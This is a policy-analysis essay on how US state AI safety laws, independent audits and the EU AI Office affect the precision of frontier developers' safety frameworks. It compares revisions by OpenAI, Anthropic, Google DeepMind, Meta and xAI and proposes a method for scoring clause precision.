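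The Commission's enforcement of its Digital Services Act suggests that it will be slow to use its powers under the AI Act. That law also requires companies, in this case large online platforms, to assess and reduce the risks they create. Christoph notes that the Commission opened a case against X within months of the rules taking effect in August 2023, but imposed no fines in the first year. It fined X €120 million in December 2025, for deceptive design and poor transparency rather than for a vague risk assessment. A similar delay under the AI Act would create the same problem as in the La Poste case, where the judges ruled on an outdated plan.

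Finally, a provider can satisfy the Office without telling the public much. Measure 10.2 requires the provider to publish only a summary of its framework, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The provider can remove sensitive details from that summary. The framework it sends to the Office might contain the 60% threshold, while the public summary refers to "appropriate capability thresholds".

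As with a redacted threshold in California, the regulator could enforce the private number but outsiders couldn't check it. A prosecutor in California would also struggle to enforce a promise that appeared only in the European document. The Office could reduce this problem by publishing anonymised examples of clauses it had accepted and rejected. These would show other providers what it considers measurable without revealing anyone's test questions.

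## Requiring precision and limiting later dilution

No American state has a supervisor with the AI Office's power to question a framework before anyone alleges a breach. State lawmakers can still discourage vagueness by requiring detailed frameworks in the statute, or by having an auditor test whether a framework is clear enough to check. They can also stop developers from rewriting a promise just before breaking it.

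### "Approaches" and "handles in detail"

California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" the ten topics, while the New York State Senate's text requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. Both states penalise a developer that fails to publish a "compliant document". Publishing a framework that falls short of the required description is therefore a violation, even if the developer has kept every promise in it.

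In California, a developer whose framework contains the vague biological-weapons clause can answer that its approach is to test "as appropriate" and apply "proportionate" safeguards. A court might reject a section that gave no information at all, but the word "approaches" gives the Attorney General little basis for challenging one that gave some.

New York's Attorney General would have better arguments. The legislature copied most of California's text, so a court would probably assume it changed these words on purpose. In its findings, the legislature also wrote that not all developers provide "consistent and sufficient" information. It called for "standardized, and objective disclosures", and a clause with no threshold is hard to describe as objective.

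A clause can still be detailed without being precise. Another invented clause might read, "Within ten days of each test, a committee of five senior staff will review the score, the test's known weaknesses and other companies' safeguards, and decide which safeguards are proportionate." This describes in detail how the developer handles a dangerous result, and a court would probably accept it. But after a score of 64%, the committee could meet on time and approve 40 hours of in-house testing. To rule that out, the statute would have to require the framework to name both the result that triggers a safeguard and the safeguard itself.

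A $1 million penalty is too small to persuade a developer to be precise if it thinks precision is against its interests, but New York's wording could still matter outside the state. A developer that publishes one framework for the whole country would have to meet New York's standard everywhere, and California could then enforce the more detailed promises. The developer's lawyers will also notice that one skipped test could lead to a penalty in each state.

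### What New York's office could add

The new office in New York's Department of Financial Services may adopt rules to implement the act "as needed". It could define "in detail" by requiring every capability threshold to come with a named test, a result that counts as reaching the threshold, and a safeguard that the developer must then apply. Neither the vague clause nor the committee clause would meet that definition, but developers would still choose their own numbers. Publishing the definition would also weaken the argument that "in detail" is too uncertain a standard to penalize developers for violating.

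The act lets the office consider further reporting requirements, including a requirement that developers send it their frameworks. The act allows redactions in documents that a developer "publishes", so the office could argue that it should receive the full text. The office could also define what counts as a "material" change to a framework, which the act does not define.

An agency's rulemaking power has limits. A rule requiring at least 300 hours of outside testing, for example, would set a safety standard that the legislature chose not to write. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), New York's highest court struck down a health agency's smoking restrictions because the agency had made policy choices that belonged to the legislature. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from an advocacy group, argues that a federal law should give agencies explicit authority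 to set and enforce standards. It praises an earlier version of the RAISE Act for requiring reasonable safety protocols, which the amended act does not require.

The office should at least be able to pay staff to read the frameworks, because large frontier developers cover its operating costs. In the German study, privacy policies were more readable where the authority had more funding.

### The clarity audit that California dropped

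SB 53 originally required more detail than New York does now. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the early July 2025 version of the bill required a developer to describe nine topics "in specific detail". These included its testing procedures, the extent to which outsiders could reproduce its risk assessments, and a schedule, in days, for reporting risks from internal use.

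Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reports that on 16 July the committee added yearly independent audits to the bill over the technology industry's objections. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said that companies would define their own protocols, publish them, "and then they will have to follow them".

The auditor would have checked whether the developer was following its protocol and whether the protocol was clear enough for anyone to tell. Given the vague biological-weapons clause and a log of 40 hours, the auditor could have reported that the wording gave no way to decide whether 40 hours was proportionate. That finding would not have triggered an automatic fine, but it would have given the Attorney General an expert's written opinion that the protocol was inadequate.

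The audits would have started in 2030, because the committee wanted to give a young auditing industry time to grow. But by 5 September, lawmakers had removed the audits and replaced "in specific detail" with "approaches". The committee's September analysis lists the removal of the audits and the simpler disclosure requirements among the changes made to address opposition.

Between those two versions, lawmakers also added "comply with" to what had been a duty to "write, implement" and publish the document. "Implement" arguably covered compliance already, but the new words removed any doubt. The final law therefore made precise promises riskier to write, while omitting the two provisions that would have discouraged vagueness by making it risky too.

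| | Description required | Check on clarity |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, July 2025 drafts | Nine topics "in specific detail" | Independent auditor, from 2030 |
| SB 53 as enacted | How the developer "approaches" ten topics | No separate check |
| Amended RAISE Act | "In detail", how the developer "handles" ten topics | No separate check, but the office can write rules |
| Illinois SB 315 | How the developer "approaches" ten topics | Audits from 2028, with no required finding on clarity |

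### What Illinois's auditors will test

Illinois is the first state to mandate independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The bill had little opposition by the end, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records a House vote of 110 to 0.

The audits will test compliance. The Illinois General Assembly's text requires the auditor to report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section on frameworks, which includes the developer's duty to follow its own framework. The auditor must also describe and explain any material deviations, recommend improvements and assess the developer's internal controls. None of these duties requires a finding on whether the framework is clear. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) likewise describes an audit of substantial compliance, controls and deviations from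 the statute.

A developer can get a better audit result for the same conduct if its framework is vaguer. Suppose an auditor finds a log showing 40 hours of in-house attacks. Under the precise clause, which promises 300 hours of outside testing, the auditor has to report a material deviation. Under the vague clause, the auditor can report substantial compliance, and the developer then publishes that result on its website.

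In the cost model, audits raise d, the chance that an authority detects and pursues a departure. If d rises from 0.3 to 0.8, precise wording adds 11.2 percentage points, rather than 4.2, to the yearly chance of a penalty. The chance of a penalty for vagueness would have to rise to 11.2% to offset this. Illinois has the same maximum penalties as New York, so the extra cost is small, at most $336,000 a year.

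The auditors' own professional rules might still impose a clarity test. Illinois requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards", and the American accounting profession's standards for this kind of work call for objective and measurable criteria. An auditor who applied them could refuse to give an opinion on "proportionate safeguards". But the act doesn't specify those standards, and the auditors may not be accountants. Adding clarity to the list of required findings would be simpler.

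The audits solve one problem with redaction by letting someone outside the company see the full framework and check a hidden 60% threshold. The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. The Attorney General's access to the report is also subject to redactions, so prosecutors may need a subpoena for the missing parts.

A developer that completed 290 of its 300 hours could cite a clean audit to support a substantial-compliance defence, although the act's penalty section doesn't contain the word "substantially".

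### Amending a promise before breaking it

All three states let a developer change its framework at any time without approval, even to weaken a promise. If the change is material, the developer has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification.

Suppose a model scores 64% on 1 March. The launch is planned for 10 March, but the outside team can't finish its 300 hours until 24 March. On 9 March the board replaces the precise clause with the vague one. The model goes on sale the next day after 40 hours of in-house testing, and the company publishes the new framework on 8 April, the last permitted day.

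The company would argue that it complied with the framework it had on the day of release. The Attorney General would answer that the only published framework still promised 300 hours. The statutes don't specify which version applies between a change to the framework and its publication. The Attorney General's reading seems better, because otherwise nobody outside the company could know which promises were in force. But the company can avoid this dispute by publishing the new text on 9 March, and it would then probably have escaped the clause lawfully.

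The ban on misleading statements still applies to the report that the company publishes with the release. That report could be misleading if it claimed compliance but left out the previous day's change. The justification for the change could also be false, for example if the company wrote that 40 hours were enough when its emails showed that the real reason was the launch date. A frank justification would be safer, and since the laws don't require a good reason, "the old requirement would have delayed our release" may be sufficient.

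An amendment on 20 March should not excuse a breach on 10 March, but a company could say, sometimes truthfully, that the new text only clarifies what the old clause meant. When OpenAI disclosed how it read its rule on autonomy, it promised in the same document to clarify the rule. A court would need evidence from before the release to tell a real clarification from an excuse.

The Federal Trade Commission dealt with a similar problem in privacy policies. In 2004 it charged Gateway Learning, the company behind the Hooked on Phonics reading products, with loosening its privacy policy and applying the new terms to data it had collected under the old ones, and the company settled. A framework law could likewise judge conduct by the promise that was public at the time.

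The table applies that rule and two stricter ones to the March release.

| Rule on amendments | What the company can do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A new version counts only after publication | Publish on 9 March and release on 10 March | Stops secret changes but not last-minute ones |
| 30 days' public notice before a weaker promise takes effect | Finish the tests by 24 March, or wait until 8 April | Slows the removal of a bad test |
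| The version in force when testing begins governs that model | Finish the tests by 24 March | Needs a definition of a new model |

At the $65 million a week assumed earlier, finishing the tests costs $130 million in delayed sales, while waiting for the notice to expire costs about $270 million. The company therefore does better by keeping its promise. But a notice period works only if it is longer than the step the developer wants to avoid. A developer that had promised a three-month outside study could instead give 30 days' notice and skip the study.

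Fixing the framework version for each model avoids that weakness and lets the developer change its rules for the next model at any time. However, a developer might relabel an updated model as new to get the looser rules. The state laws already distinguish new and "substantially modified" models from minor updates, but they let each developer describe where it draws that line.

Limits on amendments also make precise promises more expensive. Suppose a developer that can amend its framework freely avoids three-quarters of its likely breaches by changing the wording in advance, so that q falls from 0.2 to 0.05. With a $1.5 billion penalty, the extra yearly cost of precise wording falls from $63 million to about $16 million. If lawmakers prevent these amendments, the cost returns to $63 million, and the developer may write the vague clause from the start. A lawmaker who restricts amendments therefore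 also needs to penalize vagueness.

The restrictions should cover only changes that weaken a promise. A developer should be able to add a safeguard at once, and a regulator could approve the urgent replacement of a test that turned out to be broken or dangerous to run.

### California's AB 1

On 7 December 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced a bill to strengthen SB 53. Her *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) summarises the main changes. The state would assign evaluators to work inside large frontier developers, and developers would have to assess their models for catastrophic risk before using them internally or releasing them. The Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders, for example to contain an incident.

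The bill would also cover more companies. It would define a large frontier developer as one that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, replacing the $500 million revenue test. The computing threshold would fall to 10^25 operations, according to *RTFB*, a commentary on the bill's text by Mowshowitz (2026). He describes the bill as SB 53 with embedded evaluators and "actual enforcement", and notes that Attorney General Bonta is a co-sponsor. The bill has sections on compliance and penalties, but Bauer-Kahan's summary doesn't give the penalty amounts.

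The duty to assess models before release would set a minimum that a developer couldn't avoid through the wording of its framework. The weak biological-weapons clause, which only requires the developer to file a score within 90 days after release, would no longer be enough by itself. The duty would do less to fix the vague clause, because a developer could assess the risk before release and still decide for itself which safeguards were proportionate.

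The evaluators' effect on wording would depend on what they report. Evaluators inside the company would quickly see that testing had stopped after 40 hours. If they reported only broken promises, they would make precise clauses riskier for the company, as Illinois's auditors could. If they could also report that a clause is too vague to check, they would do the job of the audit dropped from SB 53 without waiting for a yearly review.

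The bill may change a good deal before it passes, if it does. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that the session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027.

### Cost, independence and premature precision

Audits are expensive, but their cost is small relative to the companies' revenue. A $5 million audit would equal 1% of revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold and less than 0.01% for one with revenue of $68 billion. The shortage of qualified auditors is a bigger problem. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the 2028 start gives the field about a year and a half to build the expertise.

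Spotting vague clauses takes much less expertise than auditing conduct, and the same is true for the AI Office. California's 2030 date made sense for audits of conduct, but a review of the frameworks' clarity could have begun in the law's first year.

Auditor independence is harder to secure. In Illinois the developer chooses and pays its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result, but an auditor who wants to be rehired next year still has a reason to be lenient. A clause that California dropped would have made negligent auditors liable for up to $10,000, which is little compared with a large audit fee.

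An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a better arrangement. The state's environmental regulator normally let factories choose and pay their own pollution auditors. For some factories, Esther Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to assign auditors at random, pay them from a central fund and recheck some of their readings. Those auditors gave far fewer false reports of compliance, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. AB 1 would follow part of this design by having the state assign evaluators.

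Other Californian bills have tried to set standards for AI auditors. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) describes a proposal to enrol AI auditors with the state and hold them to minimum standards. In June 2026, Bauer-Kahan and State Senator Jerry McNerney agreed to align AB 1405 with McNerney's SB 813, according to MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026). CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls of mandatory audits.

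Auditors who press for clarity could end up encouraging precise but weak commitments, as the AI Office could. Companies would find it harder to hide weakened commitments if auditors had to report which ones had become weaker since the previous year.

A more serious objection is that precision may be premature. Nobody knows whether 60% is the right threshold or 300 hours the right amount of testing, and a developer that has to choose a number early may choose a bad one and then train its staff to meet it. The committee's July analysis of SB 53 quotes the International AI Safety Report on the wider dilemma, which is that measures based on limited evidence may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for better evidence could leave society unprepared.

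A law can require precision without fixing the numbers for years. In its framework, the developer could promise to publish, before testing each new model, the test it will use, the score that triggers outside attacks and the number of hours those attacks will last. It would also promise not to lower those requirements for that model after seeing a result. If the 200-question test is out of date by the next model, the developer can replace it then.

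## Checking whether the wording has changed

The cost model predicts that SB 53 will make frameworks vaguer. The largest developers published frameworks before the law took effect on 1 January 2026 and have revised them since, so anyone can test the prediction by comparing the texts. The model could still be right if the wording has not changed, because the financial incentive it predicts is only about $42,000 a year for the biological-weapons clause.

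### A procedure for comparing versions

1. **Collect the texts.** Start with each developer's last version before January 2026 and add every later one, with its changelog. Include voluntary policies, because a promise that disappears from the legal document may have moved there. Record which document the developer treats as its legal framework on each date.
2. **Match the clauses.** Treat each promise as one clause and match it by subject, since developers often rearrange sections. List promises without a match as removed or added.
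3. **Score precision.** Give a point for each of five things that an outsider could identify from the wording: who must act, what triggers the duty, what the developer must do, by when, and what counts as finishing. Give half a point for a partial answer.
4. **Compare strength separately.** If any conduct that satisfies the old clause would also satisfy the new one, but not the reverse, the new clause is weaker. For a vague clause, run this test twice, using the strictest and the most lenient plausible reading.
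5. **Count the warning signs.** These are discretionary words per thousand words, thresholds that the developer removed or raised, and new exceptions.
6. **Use a second reader.** Someone who doesn't know which version is newer should repeat the scoring.

If precision falls while strength stays the same, that supports the vagueness claim. If strength falls but precision doesn't, the developer has responded by promising less rather than by writing more vaguely.

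A count of "may" should include only the uses that leave the company a choice, because the word has two meanings. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, all three sentences in the short section on outside experts use "may" to keep a choice open, as in "We may solicit and obtain input". Elsewhere, OpenAI writes of capabilities that "may emerge" after release, where the word expresses only uncertainty and gives the company no extra freedom.

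### A worked comparison of OpenAI's release rule

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, under which the company does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". Under the matching rule in the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, OpenAI won't deploy a model whose remaining risks "exceed acceptable risk levels" unless it adds measures that "sufficiently minimize risk".

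| Can an outsider identify... | April 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| who must act? | OpenAI: 1 | OpenAI: 1 |
| what triggers the duty? | The model reaches "High": ½ | Remaining risk is above "acceptable" levels: 0 |
| what OpenAI must do? | Hold the release: 1 | Hold the release: 1 |
| by when? | Before deployment: 1 | Before deployment: 1 |
| what counts as finishing? | Risks "sufficiently minimized": 0 | Measures that "sufficiently minimize" risk: 0 |
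| **Precision** | **3½** | **3** |

The older trigger earns half a point because OpenAI describes what a "High" model can do but gives no test score. To count as "High" for biological weapons, a model must give "meaningful" help to someone with basic technical training. A stricter reader might give that trigger no points, which would make the two clauses tie.

The 2025 and 2026 rules are nearly equal in strength. Suppose a model reaches the biological threshold and OpenAI releases it with its existing safeguards. Under the 2025 rule, the company has to argue that those safeguards were sufficient. Under the 2026 rule, it can argue that the remaining risk was acceptable all along, so the duty never arose. That makes the newer rule slightly easier to satisfy. But it also covers risky models that have not reached a threshold, and the new framework adds loss of control as a category.

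The most important change is in the safeguards tied to each threshold, which a count of thresholds would miss. OpenAI's 2026 framework sorts models into three tiers, and for biological and chemical weapons, Tiers 2 and 3 repeat the 2025 definitions of "High" and "Critical" almost word for word. The 2025 document required safeguards before release for a "High" model, and even during development for a "Critical" one. The 2026 document attaches no particular safeguard to any tier and relies instead on a general judgment about risk.

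The legal meaning depends on which document was binding in early 2026. In its February complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, the Midas Project treated the Preparedness Framework as OpenAI's framework under SB 53. If that was correct, the binding version of this rule became slightly vaguer in May. Otherwise, OpenAI added a binding document without withdrawing anything, because the Preparedness Framework remains in use as company policy.

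### Anthropic's binding and voluntary texts

Anthropic separated its documents before SB 53 took effect. Its Frontier Compliance Framework is its compliance document for SB 53 and other regulations, while the Responsible Scaling Policy "remains our voluntary safety policy". The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps them separate. Where legal requirements differ from the policy, Anthropic will address them in "separate documents", and in a footnote it declines to adopt any statutory definition of catastrophic risk. Anthropic also writes that the policy "may serve some regulatory requirements", which gives a prosecutor a slight basis for arguing that parts of it are binding.

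The compliance framework is clearer than the voluntary policy about which harms it covers, though it is not more precise throughout. According to the grading sheets in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), it uses figures for deaths and damage close to the statute's, but as examples rather than limits. The voluntary policy refers only to the "plain meaning" of the most extreme harms, such as existential threats.

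The voluntary policy is more exact about procedure. Anthropic promises a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and at least 200 employees must receive the unredacted version. If Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those it has already analysed in public, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. The compliance framework applies mainly to models that Anthropic has released. Its processes may also cover "some internal uses", in wording quoted by the Future of Life Institute, but an outsider couldn't tell from that phrase which uses count.

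But many of the voluntary policy's precise promises concern reports, and its promises about safety are looser. Anthropic publishes a roadmap of safety goals that are "not hard commitments". When a risk report describes a safeguard, the company promises to keep it in place or to "track and report" noteworthy changes. A developer could satisfy that clause by dropping the safeguard and disclosing that, although Anthropic also says it should itself try hard to avoid lasting changes that significantly increase risk.

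### The 2026 revision of Anthropic's policy

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's voluntary policy took effect on 24 February 2026, eight weeks after SB 53 did. GovAI compared it with the previous version, in which Anthropic implied it would pause development if it couldn't keep risks acceptable. Version 3.0 drops that implied promise and turns protection against theft by state-level hackers from a commitment into a recommendation for the whole industry.

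Most of the loss was in the strength of the commitment, so this is weaker evidence of dilution than it looks. The old pause promise depended on keeping risks "below acceptable levels", which was already vague, and a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor moved ahead without equivalent ones. GovAI's writers doubted that the company would ever have paused. They also note that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards, and ended up more positive about the revision than they began.

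Other edits made the text more precise and less demanding at once:

- The old policy had a threshold for a model that could do the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. The current one requires a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due to automation. A reader can test the new threshold more easily, but a model will reach it later.
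- Until July 2026, all staff with regular clearance were to receive unredacted risk reports. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to give them to at least 200 employees. The new number is easy to check and probably easier to meet in a growing company.

Some edits only removed ambiguity. After version 3.0 came out, readers pointed out that its test for faster AI progress could refer to either AI capabilities or researchers' productivity. Although no penalty forced it to, Anthropic specified capabilities in version 3.1, as its policy page explains (Anthropic, 2026).

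The adherence duty is an unlikely cause of these changes, because Anthropic had already put its legal commitments in another document. The ban on misleading statements still covers the voluntary policy, so the company had some legal reason for caution. But that ban gives a company more reason to delete a pause promise that management no longer intends to keep than to make it vague.

The best evidence that exact promises can lead to vaguer ones predates these laws. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and disclosed several small failures. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities, and others weren't designed to provide the sixfold safety buffer the policy required. The new version extended the testing interval from three months to six and replaced the buffer with a more general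 requirement. One lesson the company drew was that "we needed to incorporate more flexibility into our policies".

No regulator had threatened a fine. The company apparently changed the text because reporting a missed deadline was unpleasant enough, or because the deadline was bad enough. If so, B in the cost model was lower than a supporter of precise commitments would hope, and a legal penalty would only add to a burden the company already felt.

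### OpenAI's other commitments

OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework for two legal systems. It is the company's complete legal framework in California, but in the EU it is only the public summary of a fuller document that goes to the AI Office. The public text leaves out, for example, the performance levels that staff use to tell when a model may have reached a new tier, which OpenAI writes that it has "pre-determined".

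The new document is more ambitious in one respect, because it covers harms starting at about 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, whereas the Preparedness Framework concerns thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The new document also adds loss-of-control tiers, although OpenAI calls most of them "exploratory".

It also gives OpenAI a defence against the Midas Project's September complaint that OpenAI had failed to publish risk tiers for its models. OpenAI promises to estimate risks with tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", and it provides no tiers for harmful manipulation. The defence is weaker for loss of control, because OpenAI says it currently estimates the severity and probability of that risk.

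### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind updated its Frontier Safety Framework to version 3.1 in April 2026. The Future of Life Institute lists no separate compliance document for the company. In version 3.0, as METR quotes it, the biological-weapons threshold depended on additional harm "at severe scale". Version 3.1 distinguishes severe harm from harm that is significant but not severe. The institute found no detailed description of either, and if readers can't tell where the extra tier begins, it doesn't make the framework more precise. The institute's reviewers also judged that Google DeepMind had effectively abandoned the pause commitments in earlier versions.

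Meta's change is more mixed. In the framework it used in 2025, a model reached the critical level if it would "uniquely enable" a route to catastrophe, and Meta promised to stop development if it couldn't reduce that risk. Its April 2026 framework also treats a model as critical if continuing to develop it could "substantially contribute" to such a route, which is a lower bar. It adds outcomes for loss of control and more detail on how harm might happen. But the reviewers concluded that Meta, too, had retreated from its promise to pause. A single score for the whole clause would hide the fact that the trigger became broader while the promised response became weaker.

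For xAI, the institute's July report lists a framework from August 2025. It quantifies the harm it covers as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack. However, the reviewers found no procedure that connects crossing a threshold to a decision about release, so the framework, like OpenAI's new one, is clearer about what it measures than about what the company will do with the result.

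### What the published scores measure

The December 2025 evaluation by Stelling and colleagues is the most useful baseline. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with the 18% median described earlier. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words such as "severe" without measurable conditions. The companies' wording was already so imprecise in 2025 that it could not have become much less precise in 2026.

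The researchers published a score, supporting quotations and reasoning for each of 780 pairs of company and criterion. An analyst could apply the same criteria to the 2026 texts to see where they differ from the texts already scored. But the scores record only whether a commitment is present, not how good it is, so the analyst would still need separate scores for precision and strength.

METR's December 2025 survey covers the same 12 companies and gives no grades. It found capability thresholds in nine policies, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. All 12 had some provision for accountability and for updating the policy. These counts can show that a topic has disappeared, but a company could replace "we will stop" with "we may consider stopping" and still be counted the same way. METR also notes that xAI and Magic, a company that develops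 coding models, relied heavily on numerical benchmarks, unlike most of the others.

The Future of Life Institute has graded companies before and after SB 53 took effect. For the July 2026 edition, it gave a panel of seven experts evidence gathered up to 3 June. The experts graded the areas they knew best on a scale from A+ to F and chose their own weights for the indicators. The institute then averaged their grades. The table shows these averages beside the grades from the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

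| Company | Framework text in the July 2026 evidence | December 2025 grade | July 2026 grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Compliance framework of March 2026 and voluntary policy of April 2026 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework of April 2025 | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Version 3.1, April 2026 | C+ | C |
| Meta | Frameworks of July 2025 and April 2026 | D+ | C- |
| xAI | Framework of August 2025 | D+ | D |
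| Alibaba Cloud | None | F | D- |

These grades don't closely reflect the wording of the frameworks. xAI's grade fell even though the December panel had probably read the same August 2025 text. Alibaba's grade rose although it had no framework, partly because reviewers gave it credit for having safety teams. OpenAI's July grade is based on its voluntary policy, since the grading sheet's list of frameworks omits the binding one that OpenAI had published six days before the cut-off. Anthropic's grade rose even though the same report criticised the company for dropping the pause promise.

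The panel's written comments are more informative. Reviewers found that thresholds were still rarely quantitative and that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened their pause commitments. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement. The reviewers' finding is mainly about how strong the commitments are. It is also not an independent check on Stelling and colleagues' evaluation, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence, and that evaluation was done at SaferAI.

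### Rival explanations

**Competition** is Anthropic's main stated reason for version 3.0. The company argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told TIME unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Gallagher also cites pressure from investors who won't accept safety commitments that reduce their returns.

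Competition should produce weaker promises and promises that depend on what rivals do, and Anthropic's new policy has both. For example, Anthropic will delay a highly capable model to match its competitors' safety measures only if it has strong evidence that all the relevant competitors can make a strong case for safety. Competition explains the loss of the pause commitments better than fear of a $1 million penalty does, since a week's delay could cost a large developer 65 times that amount.

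**Immature testing.** Anthropic said it dropped fixed tests in 2024 because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. In February 2026, it wrote that ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for automated AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like". In its framework, Microsoft likewise defended qualitative thresholds because they offer "important flexibility" while the field's understanding is still developing.

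If gaps in testing science explain the vague wording, we would expect developers to be vague about test scores but exact about deadlines, reviewers and publication, which don't depend on new science. Anthropic's voluntary policy fits that pattern. OpenAI's section on outside experts doesn't, because a company can promise to consult an expert before a release even if testing science is incomplete. Legal caution could plausibly explain those three uses of "may", and so could a wish to keep release schedules flexible.

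The EU Code of Practice took effect for providers a few months before SB 53, and it calls for measurable tiers. OpenAI's four risk categories match the Code's. OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks also share distinctive wording, including "scale and probability of harm" and "appropriate safety margins". The companies probably didn't arrive at that language separately, and may have borrowed it from each other or adapted it from the Code. The Code could therefore have made some parts of the binding texts more precise while SB 53 made other parts vaguer, and a score for the whole document would combine the two effects.

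**New leadership.** A new executive or policy author may have different views about what a framework is for. GovAI reports that Holden Karnofsky led the work on Anthropic's version 3.0, but Anthropic doesn't list a change of leadership among its reasons. An analyst should record who wrote and approved each version, then check whether the wording changed when those people changed or when the law did.

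The public texts so far show that developers have weakened several voluntary promises, and competition is a good explanation for most of these cases. The binding documents leave their authors a great deal of discretion, and one OpenAI clause may have become slightly vaguer. Nobody has yet shown that the threat of a penalty caused developers to weaken their promises or caused any change in the OpenAI clause.

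### Comparisons that could isolate enforcement

New York's amended RAISE Act will allow a better test from 1 January 2027, because it requires detail that should make binding documents more precise. The same companies' voluntary policies can serve as a comparison group, since the same competitors, testing problems and executives influence both kinds of document.

Suppose the average precision of binding documents rises from 2.5 to 3.1 out of 5 during 2027, while that of voluntary documents rises from 3.0 to 3.2. The increase is 0.4 larger for the binding documents (0.6 versus 0.2). This difference is an estimate of the law's effect if both kinds of document would have changed by the same amount without the law.

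Moving clauses between documents would distort this estimate. If a developer moved a precise promise from its voluntary policy to its binding framework, one average would rise and the other would fall, even though the company had written nothing new. The analyst should track such moves separately. Companies that publish frameworks but are too small for the state laws to cover could help as a second comparison group. Cohere and Magic might qualify, though small companies often copy the leaders.

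The sample will be tiny. If each of five developers' frameworks were equally likely to become more or less precise, all five would become more precise by chance about 3% of the time (1 in 32). That result would be decent evidence if the developers acted independently, but they read one another's frameworks. Some may also have written their current texts with New York in mind, which would hide part of the effect. And because the act introduces both a higher maximum penalty and the duty of detail, we couldn't tell from a change in 2027 which of the two mattered.

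Illinois's audits, which start in January 2028, could help with this check because they will expose breaches without testing whether the frameworks are clear. The cost model therefore predicts that frameworks will become more precise after New York's law takes effect, then somewhat vaguer after the Illinois audits start. Competition and immature testing give no reason to expect a reversal on those dates.

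Another test would be possible after the first penalty for breaking a framework. An analyst could compare the punished company's next version with those of its rivals, much as Rogers and Van Buskirk followed companies after securities lawsuits. OpenAI's next framework will be a poor one to test, because the company began rewriting it after the Hugging Face attack and before California sued.

Regulators could run better comparisons than outsiders. The AI Office receives unredacted frameworks and their updates, so it could score them every year and publish the averages without revealing any company's thresholds. Everyone else should save copies of the current public frameworks before 1 January 2027, because the state laws require developers to publish a changed framework but don't expressly require them to keep the old one online.
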